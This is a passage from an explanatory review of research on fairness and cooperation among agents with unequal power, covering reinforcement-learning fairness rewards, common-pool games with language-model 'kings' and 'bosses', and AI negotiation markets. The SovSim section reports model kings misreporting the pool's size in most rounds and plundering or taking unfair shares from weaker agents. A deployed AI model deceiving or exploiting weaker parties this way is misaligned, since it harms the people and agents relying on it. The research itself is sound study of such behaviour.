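If players differ in productivity, equal endowments are no longer the best arrangement for cooperation. A player with productivity 1.3 loses 0.35 on every token it contributes, while a partner with productivity 1.9 loses only 0.05. Moving tokens from the first player to the second reduces the larger temptation and gives the productive player more to withhold. For two players, the split that requires the least patience is

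e₁/e₂ = √( r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁)) ),

which gives the more productive player about 69% of the tokens in this case. There is always a limit, since full cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds too much.

Aligned inequality produced the largest total in the experiment, 55.1% more than the players' endowments, compared with 43.8% when only productivity differed. But nearly all of the increase went to the stronger player. The weaker player got 70.8 tokens a round, about the same as the 72.2 it got with equal endowments. It also became more dependent on its partner, because the amount it could keep if nobody contributed (its security level) fell from 50 to 25.

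Under misaligned inequality, full cooperation is not an equilibrium however patient the players are, because the rich player would get 72.5 if both contributed everything and can secure 75 by contributing nothing. The pair can still cooperate partially. If each contributes 25 tokens, which is everything the poor player has and a third of what the rich player has, the poor player gets 40 and the rich player gets 90. Each gets 15 more than if neither contributed, and the arrangement is stable at any δ above about 0.37. Both players contributed exactly these amounts in 12.4% of rounds.

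The rich players matched or exceeded the fraction their partner had given in the previous round only 44.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the poor players. It's unclear whether the rich players were being selfish or had a different idea of equal treatment, because matching the number of tokens rather than the fraction is also a kind of reciprocity, and it favours whoever has more.

These results are mainly about whether cooperation lasts. The game's rules divide the fund equally and let no player exclude another, so the weaker player is guaranteed its share. An AI agent with few resources wouldn't usually have that guarantee.

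### Adding fairness to a learner's reward

A designer can try to make learners cooperate by changing the reward they learn from. One well-known method is inequity aversion, which penalises a learner when its rewards differ from those of others. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted it from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 economic model of human behaviour.

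In games with many time steps, two agents may get the same amount at different moments. The method therefore compares smoothed rewards, where k sets how quickly past rewards fade:

e_i(t) = δk × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t).

Here e stands for this smoothed reward, no longer for an endowment. Agent i, one of N agents, then learns from

r_i − α/(N − 1) × (sum over the others j of max(e_j − e_i, 0)) − β/(N − 1) × (sum over the others j of max(e_i − e_j, 0)).

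The α term penalises the agent for being behind the others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead.

Social value orientation is a measure from social psychology of how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. The version for learners that Demir and colleagues use expresses the comparison as an angle:

θ_i = arctan(average smoothed reward of the others / e_i).

The agent learns from r_i − w × |θ* − θ_i|, where θ* is a target angle that the designer chooses and w is the strength of the penalty. If θ* is 45°, the penalty is zero when the agent gets the same amount as the others' average. An agent that gets twice that average has a θ_i of about 27°, and one that gets half has a θ_i of about 63°, so both receive the same penalty.

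Both methods change only the reward that a learner tries to increase. They transfer nothing to the agent that has less, so a weaker agent benefits only if the stronger one changes its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion helped in some tasks but not others, and that other agents could sometimes exploit inequity-averse agents quite easily.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined concern for others with concern for equality. For two agents, their formula is

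(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average, the simplest form of social value orientation. Lower values of ρ give more importance to whichever agent has less. If one agent gets 9, the other gets 1 and a = 0.5, the formula gives 5 at ρ = 1 and 1.8 at ρ = −1, and it approaches 1 as ρ falls further. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to expected future rewards in two apple-collecting games. Their agents earned more as a group and shared more equally than either plain learners or inequity-averse ones. But the agents all had the same abilities and reward functions, so a gap in earnings was a fairly good sign that someone was free-riding.

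### How equality can reward defection

That sign is misleading when agents differ, like Demir and colleagues' two prisoners. The table lists A first, and B serves five extra years in every outcome.

| Moves | Years in prison | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

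Here each year counts as −1, and inequity aversion is applied to a single round. B is always behind, by five years if both cooperate and by two if B alone defects. When A cooperates, B gets −6 − 5α by cooperating and −5 − 2α by defecting. Inequity aversion thus raises B's advantage from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, and the same is true when A defects. The β term doesn't reduce B's incentive to defect, because B is never ahead.

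When neither prisoner has earlier convictions, the same formula can encourage cooperation, as its designers intended. A prisoner who defects against a cooperator gets a sentence three years shorter than the cooperator's, so the advantage of defecting falls to 1 − 3β. Each prisoner prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is above one third.

In the unequal case, A is always ahead, so its advantage from defecting is 1 − 3β whatever B does. If β is above one third, A cooperates while B defects, so A serves three years and B serves five. Compared with mutual cooperation, B serves one year less and A serves two years more. If β is below one third, both defect and B serves seven years. A penalty for inequality can therefore help the disadvantaged prisoner at the other's expense, or leave both worse off than under mutual cooperation.

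Demir and colleagues fix this by applying the fairness penalty to the rescaled scores, in which B's six years become (−6 + 8)/3 = 0.67. B then gets −6 by cooperating with a cooperator and −5 − β by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when β is above 1. This threshold is higher than one third only because rescaling reduces a gap of three years to 1.

### Three changes and four tests

Demir and colleagues made three changes to both inequity aversion and social value orientation. They rescaled each agent's smoothed reward using the lowest and highest values it had reached so far. They also multiplied the fairness penalty by a separate weight for each agent, so that a designer could hold agents with more influence to a stricter standard. Finally, they no longer required every agent to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent instead estimates how well the others are doing, updates those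 estimates when another agent is in view, and gets information about absent agents from those it can see.

They tested the changes in two games, each with two kinds of inequality. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other is penalised. In Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one place. The agents can also "zap" one another out of the game for 25 time steps.

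In a coin-collecting game with unequal rewards, one agent got 0.5 per coin and the other got 1.5. Plain learners took every coin they could reach, and their average return fell to zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less with the high-reward agent, and social value orientation barely helped. With the modified version of inequity aversion, both agents collected only their own coins.

In a version of Harvest with unequal rewards, five agents got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the others. This was probably due in part to the settings of α = 3 and β = 0.05, which made being behind 60 times as bad as being ahead by the same amount. Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward ones with zaps because that narrowed the gap. With the changed methods,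 both groups collected apples and the targeted zapping disappeared.

In a version of Coins with unequal abilities, when one particular agent took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. This apparent advantage backfired among plain learners, because the other agent collected most of those coins. The changed methods led to cooperation faster than the ordinary ones.

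In one version of Harvest, five agents could zap a wider area than the others. Ordinary inequity aversion raised overall returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The modified methods reduced zapping and gave both types similar returns.

Demir and colleagues report results for each type of agent, so their study provides evidence about how the weaker agents fared as well as about cooperation in general. The clearest case is Harvest with unequal rewards, where ordinary inequity aversion stopped the agents that had less from collecting anything.

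The researchers tested all three changes together, so it's harder to tell which one was responsible. The individual weights also don't always follow the stated principle. In the Coins game where one agent had a special ability, that agent's inequity aversion weight was only 8, while the ordinary agent's was 13.5. The weights may have worked partly because they suited the particular game, rather than because they asked more of the stronger agent.

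Rescaling is also lenient toward agents confined to a low range of outcomes. The top of that range is the best outcome an agent has reached so far, so in these games stronger agents can keep it low by keeping a weaker agent poor.

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) describes an older method that addresses differences in influence more directly. Each agent estimated how different its surroundings would be if another agent were absent, then multiplied the other's reward by that impact before comparing it with its own. This made it take more responsibility for less influential agents. In Harvest, groups trained this way earned 39% more in total than inequity-averse groups, but this doesn't establish that the least influential agents got more of that total.

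### When only one agent cares

A designer can also make an agent value another's payoff without comparing the two. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did this with agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and how much it will learn from them. Leaving the learning part aside, each agent tries to maximise

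(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × its partner's expected payoff.

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 considers only its partner. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When both had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in 19.5% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 99.1% at 0.7.

When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it cooperated while its partner defected. The selfish agent got about 5 points a round and the other got about 0. The reason is in the formula. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better than defecting by

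5λ − p − 1.

At λ = 0.6 this is positive even when p is 0, so the agent prefers to cooperate even with a partner it predicts will defect. In a further test against a partner that always defected, such an agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. Its security level was 1, but it no longer had an incentive to secure that payoff.

Because the formula values total benefit, an agent with weaker concern can also treat a selfish partner better than a generous one. At λ = 0.3, cooperating is better if the partner will defect, because the agent gives up 1 point to provide 4. It is worse if the partner will cooperate, because the agent gives up 2 points to provide 3.

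Selfish agents that learned to predict each other never cooperated with each other, so better prediction did not make up for their lack of concern. Planning ahead mattered mainly when the partner reciprocated. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in 95% when it considered two.

This study, which measures each agent's own payoff, suggests that building concern for others into only some agents mostly benefits the agents without it. If one developer builds in concern and its competitors don't, the competitors' agents can take advantage of that developer's agents. Building concern only into powerful agents would be more promising, because the benefits would go to weaker ones. But λ doesn't depend on who needs help, so a powerful agent would also give way to a selfish agent as powerful as itself.

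Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent reduce its concern for a partner that shows none in return, but they haven't built this. It would make exploitation harder, as extortion did when both learners could use it. It could also leave a weak partner unprotected if the agent mistakes an inability to return favours for unwillingness. The agents in this study all had the same payoffs and moves, so they never had to make that distinction.

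### Rewarding a group by its weakest member

A different approach gives every agent in a group the same reward, equal to the score of whichever member did worst:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_N).

Under this rule, a strong agent can raise its own reward only by improving the position of the weakest. Wei and colleagues' formula approaches the rule as ρ falls, provided every agent has some weight. Researchers tested the rule in 2022 in simulated evolution and reinforcement learning, and reported that it made behaviour fairer while also maximising individual outcomes.

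In the two-prisoner example, the outcome depends on the scale. If the rule uses actual years, B is always the worst off, so both prisoners try to shorten B's sentence. A cooperates, B defects, and B serves five years, its best possible result. If the rule uses rescaled scores, the worst score is highest when both cooperate, and B serves six years. Rescaling removes B's incentive to defect, but B's five extra years no longer count as a disadvantage that anyone should make up for.

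Sharing one reward can also make learning harder. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for learning agents, notes that an agent with a common reward can't easily tell which of its actions earned the reward, and can benefit from the others' work without contributing. A reward based on the weakest member may make it even harder to tell which actions helped, because anything that doesn't affect that member leaves the reward unchanged. If the weakest agent can't improve at all, the reward gives the group nothing to learn from.

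No later experiment seems to have tried this rule on agents with unequal power or ability, where it would matter most. A useful test would compare the weakest agent's own payoff under the rule with its payoff under inequity aversion, with and without rescaling. The rule also requires someone to set the reward of every agent in the group. A company could do that for its own agents, but not for agents belonging to the firms they deal with.

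## What do language models do when one of them holds power over the rest?

In Coins and Harvest, a stronger agent might earn more per item or zap a wider area. Researchers have since given a language-model agent a power those agents lacked, the right to take everything the others leave behind. Language-model agents in these games don't learn from a reward as they play, so the outcome depends on how a trained model already tends to act when a prompt puts it in charge.

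### The commons before there was a king

GovSim, the forerunner of this work, simulates agents with equal power. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish they leave double each month, so together they can take 50 tons from a full lake without shrinking the stock. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends.

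Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested, all long since superseded, never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. The researchers also gave a group of four agents three months to settle on a norm, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit. Survival fell to 33.3%, and a measure of equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The newcomer had no more power than the other agents.

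### Workers, peasants, bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, made one agent more powerful without telling it to be greedy. In this simulation, called SovSim, four copies of the same model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Each agent takes a multiple of 3, normally up to 30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 120, unless less than 12 remains, in which case the pool collapses. An agent's payoff in a round is

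(amount it took) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4.

Taking a dollar from the pool therefore gives the taker a third of a dollar but lowers everyone's payoff, including the taker's, by a quarter of a dollar. The taker gains a net twelfth of a dollar, and the other three each lose a quarter of a dollar.

Borah compared four conditions:

- Four equal citizens choose at the same time.
- Three workers choose first. A boss sees what they took and chooses last, with the same limit of 30.
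- Three peasants choose first. A king sees what they took and can take everything that remains.
- The king also learns the true size of the pool before the peasants choose, and announces a figure to them that may be false.

To test whether words like "king" prompt a model to play a tyrant, Borah renamed the roles "Agent D" and "Agent A" for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models behaved much as before.

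### What plunder is worth to a king

If each agent takes 15, 60 remains and the pool grows back to 120. Each agent gets 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. A king that empties the pool in the first round gets 120/3 = 40 if the peasants took nothing, and 25 if they took 15 each. Even a king that cares only about itself therefore does worse by emptying the pool early, as long as the peasants would have kept taking 15 each.

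Plunder gains the king 5 in the current round but loses it 20 in every later one. In a game with no fixed end, restraint therefore earns the king at least as much as plunder if its discount factor δ is 0.2 or higher, which requires little patience. In a game of 12 rounds, a selfish king does best against such peasants by taking 15 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last, for a total payoff of 245.

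But self-interest gives the king a reason only to preserve the pool, not to share the harvest fairly. If the peasants took nothing, the king could take 60 every round, keep the pool full and get 35 a round, while each peasant got 15 from its share of what remained.

### Survival, payoffs and inequality

Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table combines the results for all eleven models. Equality is 1 when all four agents earn the same and 0.25 when one earns everything.

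| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Average total payoff | Average equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal citizens | 52 of 55 | 11.7 | 894 | 1.00 |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 9.5 | 712 | 0.95 |
| King | 15 of 55 | 5.0 | 340 | 0.85 |
| King that can lie | 7 of 55 | 3.7 | 249 | 0.71 |

The citizens succeeded partly because of the payoff rule. In SovSim, an agent that takes 30 while the others take 15 gains only 1.25 in that round, whereas an agent in GovSim keeps everything it catches. The temptation to take more is therefore weak in SovSim, which makes the kings' behaviour more striking.

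The averages for kings combine very different results from individual models. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a king, DeepSeek V3.2 did so in three of five runs, and o3 in two. The other seven models never did. In the first round, the kings played by Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 took everything that remained.

Grok 4.1 produced the most extreme outcome when the king could lie. The total payoff was 40 and equality was 0.25, which means that the king took all 120 and the peasants got nothing. This is the most a king can get by taking everything immediately, but it is a sixth of what the king would have earned from 12 rounds of equal restraint.

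Five runs per model is a small sample, and effectively smaller for some models because Borah set the models to choose their most likely output each time. Several models produced identical results in all five runs. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king fell from 100% to 80%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 0%.

### A surviving pool can still be shared unfairly

GPT-5 lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a boss, so it did as well on survival as equal citizens. But its boss took about 30 a round and its workers about 9 each. Those choices leave 63 in the pool, enough for it to grow back fully, and give the boss a payoff of 25.75 a round and each worker 18.75. If this continues for eleven rounds and everyone takes 30 in the last, the boss ends with about 293 and each worker with about 216. The four payoffs add up to 942, which equals the average total that Borah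 reports.

These workers preserved the pool by taking less to allow for a larger take by the boss. One worker, played by o3, explained that it expected the boss to take 30, which would leave only about 10 for each of the three workers, so it took 9. The boss in that run matched the workers by taking 9, judging that the extra 2.50 from taking the maximum wasn't worth the risk of provoking them. The bosses played by DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, however, took more than an equal share in at least 95% of rounds.

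The two most reliable kings also treated their peasants differently. GPT-4o's king usually took a moderate amount until round 11 and then about 75 in round 12, which is close to the best plan for a selfish king. Borah's figures imply that the king earned roughly 275 over the game and each peasant roughly 225. The peasants earned much more than they would have under a plundering king, but somewhat less than the 240 they would have earned under equal restraint.

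Gemini's peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while its king did so in only one of the twelve. The king probably ended up with less than the peasants did. An agent that moves last can preserve the pool only by taking less whenever the others take more, so even a very powerful agent can end up with less if the others don't hold back.

### Why do models that know better still plunder?

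Borah tested six of the models on the reasoning that the game requires, with 50 questions for each skill. They nearly always calculated the next round's pool correctly. When asked to choose between plundering the pool immediately and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, they chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king, it emptied or nearly emptied the pool in the first round.

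In one run, GPT-4o-mini, acting as king, took 72 of the 78 units available. It compared the payoffs from different amounts for that month only, and said the remaining 6 would let the pool regenerate. The pool collapsed because fewer than 12 units remained. The published prompts don't mention that threshold, but taking 72 was a poor choice even without it, since the remaining 6 would only have doubled to 12.

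The prompts may also have encouraged short-sightedness by giving the formula for "your payoff this month" and the number of months left without ever telling the agent to maximise its total. The reasoning test presented the long-term comparison to the model, whereas in the game the king had to think of making it. A king that plundered may have overlooked the future, or it may have taken the monthly payoff as its goal. Rerunning the game with an explicit instruction to maximise the 12-round total would help distinguish these explanations.

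The king wasn't always the main cause of the collapse. Peasants played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often argued that they should take the maximum of 30 while they could, because the king would take whatever they left. One o4-mini peasant added that the game had a known last round, so by backward induction everyone would take the maximum in every round. Borah calls this pessimism game-theoretically rational. It is rational in a one-round game, but the conclusion doesn't follow in this one.

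Suppose two rounds remain and the peasants have left 60. If the king takes all 60, it gets 20 and the game ends. If it takes nothing, it gets 15 now and the pool grows back to 120. Even if the peasants then take 30 each, the king can take the last 30 for another 10, a total of 25. A selfish king that looks one round ahead will therefore take nothing.

A peasant can use this by taking nothing. If the other two peasants take 30 each and the third also takes 30, the third gets 10 and the pool collapses. If the third takes nothing, it leaves 60 for the king to preserve and gets 15 now and 10 in the last round. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round doesn't have to unravel cooperation here, because the pool carries over from one round to the next. The pessimistic peasants would have been right about a king like the one GPT-4o-mini played, but only because that king didn't pursue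 its own interest very well.

Borah blames the powerful agent (the king) for most collapses because, across the six models in the main comparison, survival time falls steeply as the king takes a larger share of what remains (a correlation of −0.93). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because taking most of the remainder is how a pool collapses, so the two measures are bound to be correlated. The same amount is also a larger share when the peasants have left less. For example, the peasants played by o4-mini took an average of 27 each in the first round, which left the king only 39.

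### When the king can lie

Kings that could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across six models. Most understated it, which gives peasants a reason to take less. The lying isn't very surprising, since the prompt told the king that its announcement did not need to be true. The peasants also knew that it might be false.

Among these six models, lying made no statistically significant difference to how long the pool lasted, compared with a king that couldn't lie. But average equality fell by 0.10, and the kings took a larger share of what remained. A king could also lie to preserve the pool. In one run, o3's king announced 80 when the pool held 120 and then took nothing, reasoning that a full pool was worth more to it than a quick gain.

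A model's restraint with one kind of power did not reliably predict its restraint with another. Gemini's groups lasted all 12 rounds when the king couldn't lie, but only three when it could. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, survived in three of five runs with each kind of king.

### How human kings behaved

SovSim copies an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played a single round. In 19 of the groups, a king had power over a common pool of 120, and the payoff formula was the one Borah later used. These groups earned less than groups of equals. Bosses made no significant difference in the common-pool version.

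Because there are no later rounds, a purely selfish king should take everything. On average, each peasant left 13.41 of the 30 it could have taken, so about 70 remained in the pool. The kings took about 48 of that.

Borah reports that human kings took 18.16 and concludes that GPT-4o, at 17.40, is the closest to human behaviour. But 18.16 is the amount that kings took beyond 30, because Cox and colleagues plotted the king's decision as 30 minus the amount taken. Borah also treats 13.41, the amount left by each peasant, as the whole pool left for the king, though a king could not have taken 18.16 from a pool that small. The table corrects both figures and compares the human kings with the models' kings in their first round.

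| Who played the king | Left for the king | King took | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70 | 48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 17 | 21% |
| o3 | 61 | 13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 39 | 29 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 73 | 96% |

GPT-4o's king was therefore much more restrained than the human kings, and o4-mini's king took the share closest to theirs. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is more generous than people, because the human kings gave up money by leaving anything, while the models' kings had eleven more rounds in which to benefit from a healthy pool. The comparison reflects worse on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, whose kings took a larger share than the human kings even though they had later rounds to consider and the humans did not.

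A human experiment with repeated play is closer to the models' situation. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) found that unequal power still reduced efficiency, and more so when people took from a common resource than when they contributed to one. In the taking version, those who moved first also earned less than the powerful player who moved second.

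The 2011 experiment also included a contributing version. Each person started with 10 dollars and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which tripled in value, and a king could then take from the fund. The possible payoffs were the same as in the common-pool game, but kings took an average of only 0.63, compared with 18.16 on the same scale in the common-pool game. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who puts money into a fund appears generous, while one who takes from a common pool appears self-interested, even if both leave the king with the same options.

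Borah left the contributing version out of SovSim, partly because standard theories predict the same behaviour in both versions. It would be worth adding to test whether a powerful model is also gentler with what weaker agents have given than with what they have merely left. Many AI agents would, like those contributors, produce something that a stronger agent could then take.

### Leaders without a right to take more

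An agent can hold power over others without having a right to their resources. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates proposed a policy for the next harvest, and the other agents voted. Only the winner saw the true harvest figures, and it could misreport them, but it had no right to harvest more than the others.

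Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and the groups' welfare by 55.4%. The agents most often elected candidates prompted to value the group's reward. A leader's information advantage therefore doesn't always ruin the group, at least when the leader can't take more than others and has to win the next election. It is hard to tell which protection mattered most, because the leader also gave the group a common plan, which alone could have helped.

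In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents governed a fishery as a group and could fine one another, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the harvest couldn't support everyone and a weak member most needed protection, that advantage disappeared.

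Other recent experiments study authority without asking agents to divide a resource. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) tests whether a team performs better when a manager agent can send work back to the agents below it. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) pairs roles such as judge and lawyer to test whether status affects models' conversations as it does people's. Deployed agents are more likely to have these forms of power than a king's, but neither experiment is designed to show whether a strong agent leaves a weak one its share.

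### Separating the king from the peasants

The same model plays every role in SovSim, so the agents in a group differ in power but not in skill. This makes it hard to tell whether a pool survived because the king showed restraint or because the peasants gave it little reason to plunder. Mixed groups would help separate these explanations. For example, researchers could put a Gemini king over o4-mini peasants and see whether it still preserved the pool when the peasants took nearly the maximum. They could also put GPT-4o peasants under a GPT-4o-mini king.

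The peasants also can't talk, punish the king or leave. Their only response is to take more from a pool they need themselves. In GovSim, communication reduced overuse by 21% among equal agents. It is less clear whether talking would help the peasants, because they could agree on a joint limit but couldn't hold the king to one.

No published experiment seems to have put the strongest models of late 2026 in the king's position. Even *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a GovSim study from August, used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may be better at recognizing that emptying the pool is a mistake. That would probably keep more pools from collapsing, but it could also lead to more bosses like GPT-5, which kept the pool full and took more than three times as much from it as each worker did.

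## Do stronger models get better deals from weaker ones?

A king in SovSim could take whatever the peasants left. In most trade, however, the stronger side needs the other's consent, so its strength affects the terms of the deal. A weaker agent may get a worse price but still end up with more than its outside option, which is what it would have without the deal. Losing protection is a different harm. It happens when an agent ends up below its outside option, or when others break a rule with it that they keep with each other, such as a rule against lying.

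### A fair rule that favours the stronger side

Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree on a split. If they fail to agree, A gets 40 elsewhere and B gets nothing. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

(A's share − 40) × (B's share − 0).

An equal split gives 10 × 50 = 500, and a split of 80 and 20 gives 40 × 20 = 800. The product is highest, at 900, when A gets 70 and B gets 30, so that each gains 30 from the deal.

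This Nash bargaining solution has a real claim to fairness. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) explain in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that it wastes nothing and is impartial between the players. If B had the outside option instead of A, B would get the 70. But A still gets more than twice as much as B, and every extra 10 in A's outside option adds 5 to A's share.

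The calculation also doesn't depend on how the outside options came about. If A could inflict a loss of 20 on B whenever talks failed, B's payoff without a deal would be −20 and the Nash split would be 80 for A and 20 for B. A would profit from its power to harm B without ever using it. A norm against such threats would restore the split of 70 and 30, so a worse price can result from a lack of protection.

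B could reply that an equal split is fairer, and that A has no good reason to refuse it because 50 is more than A's outside option of 40. Maximising the smaller payoff would lead to this split, but maximising the total wouldn't favour any split, because the total is always 100. If A's outside option were 60, though, A would reject an equal split, and B would have to accept less than 40 to get a deal.

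### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases in which agents follow incompatible rules for choosing among deals that benefit both. The term doesn't cover plain greed. For example, if one deal gives the two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, the second player prefers the second deal, but no impartial rule would select it.

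Stastny and colleagues trained learners separately and then had them play each other, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiating agent. Some learners used LOLA, the shaping method described earlier. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns how to cooperate under a given fairness rule and punishes departures from it. The rule was to maximise either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

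In the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had not played together before usually cooperated. In two games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same rule and much worse when they had learned different ones.

In one of those games, the agents could collect some coins only by acting together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. Taking them every time produced the highest total payoff, while a more equal arrangement let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat learners punished some moves as defection even though those moves followed a different impartial rule. Other agents could therefore mistake a weaker agent for a defector when it claims compensation under its own idea of fairness.

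The researchers then built agents that accept several rules and switch when the partner seems to follow a different one. In the simpler bargaining game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts both rules follows whichever one its partner uses if the partner accepts only one, and Stastny and colleagues argue that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable.

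The weaker side probably has more reason to be flexible. In the example above, failing to agree on an equal split would lower A's payoff by 10 and B's by 50. Stastny and colleagues didn't test this, because both agents in their bargaining games got 0 if they failed to cooperate. If the weaker side does have more reason to be flexible, sincere disagreement about fairness would tend to end in the stronger side's favour.

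### Opus against Haiku in a market for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people get worse deals when a weaker model represents them. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. The employees' agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

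Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants had to honour the deals from only one run, an all-Opus run that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody was held to a bad deal made by Haiku.

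The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
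| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the price differences are about 12% to 13% of the average price. Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same one for $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is less informative than the ones in the table because it doesn't compare the same items. Even the estimates in the table may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

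People with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, since most did prefer the stronger model and the sample is too small to distinguish that from an even split. The result is still striking because participants had seen the results of all four runs when they answered, while in an ordinary market they would see only one.

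Project Deal is good evidence that a weaker model gets a worse price, at least among friendly colleagues trading second-hand goods. It provides little evidence about loss of protection, because no agent could take an item without the other's agreement and Anthropic chose not to make the market adversarial. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller price gap in simulated retail haggling, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable.

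Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* tried the same idea with employees who each gave away a book. Researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiated outcomes more than the instructions did.

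Yale researchers have since run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to see which does best. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't identify the models or the winner, so it isn't yet clear whether the results fit the pattern in Project Deal. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark co-authored by other Yale researchers, tests language-model agents on cases from MBA negotiation courses. Several agents matched or beat top business-school students, so a person who haggles with such an agent unaided may well be the weaker party.

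### Capability or provider?

Opus and Haiku come from the same developer, so Project Deal can't show what happens when the stronger model comes from a different company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract 9,840 times. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand there was. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value.

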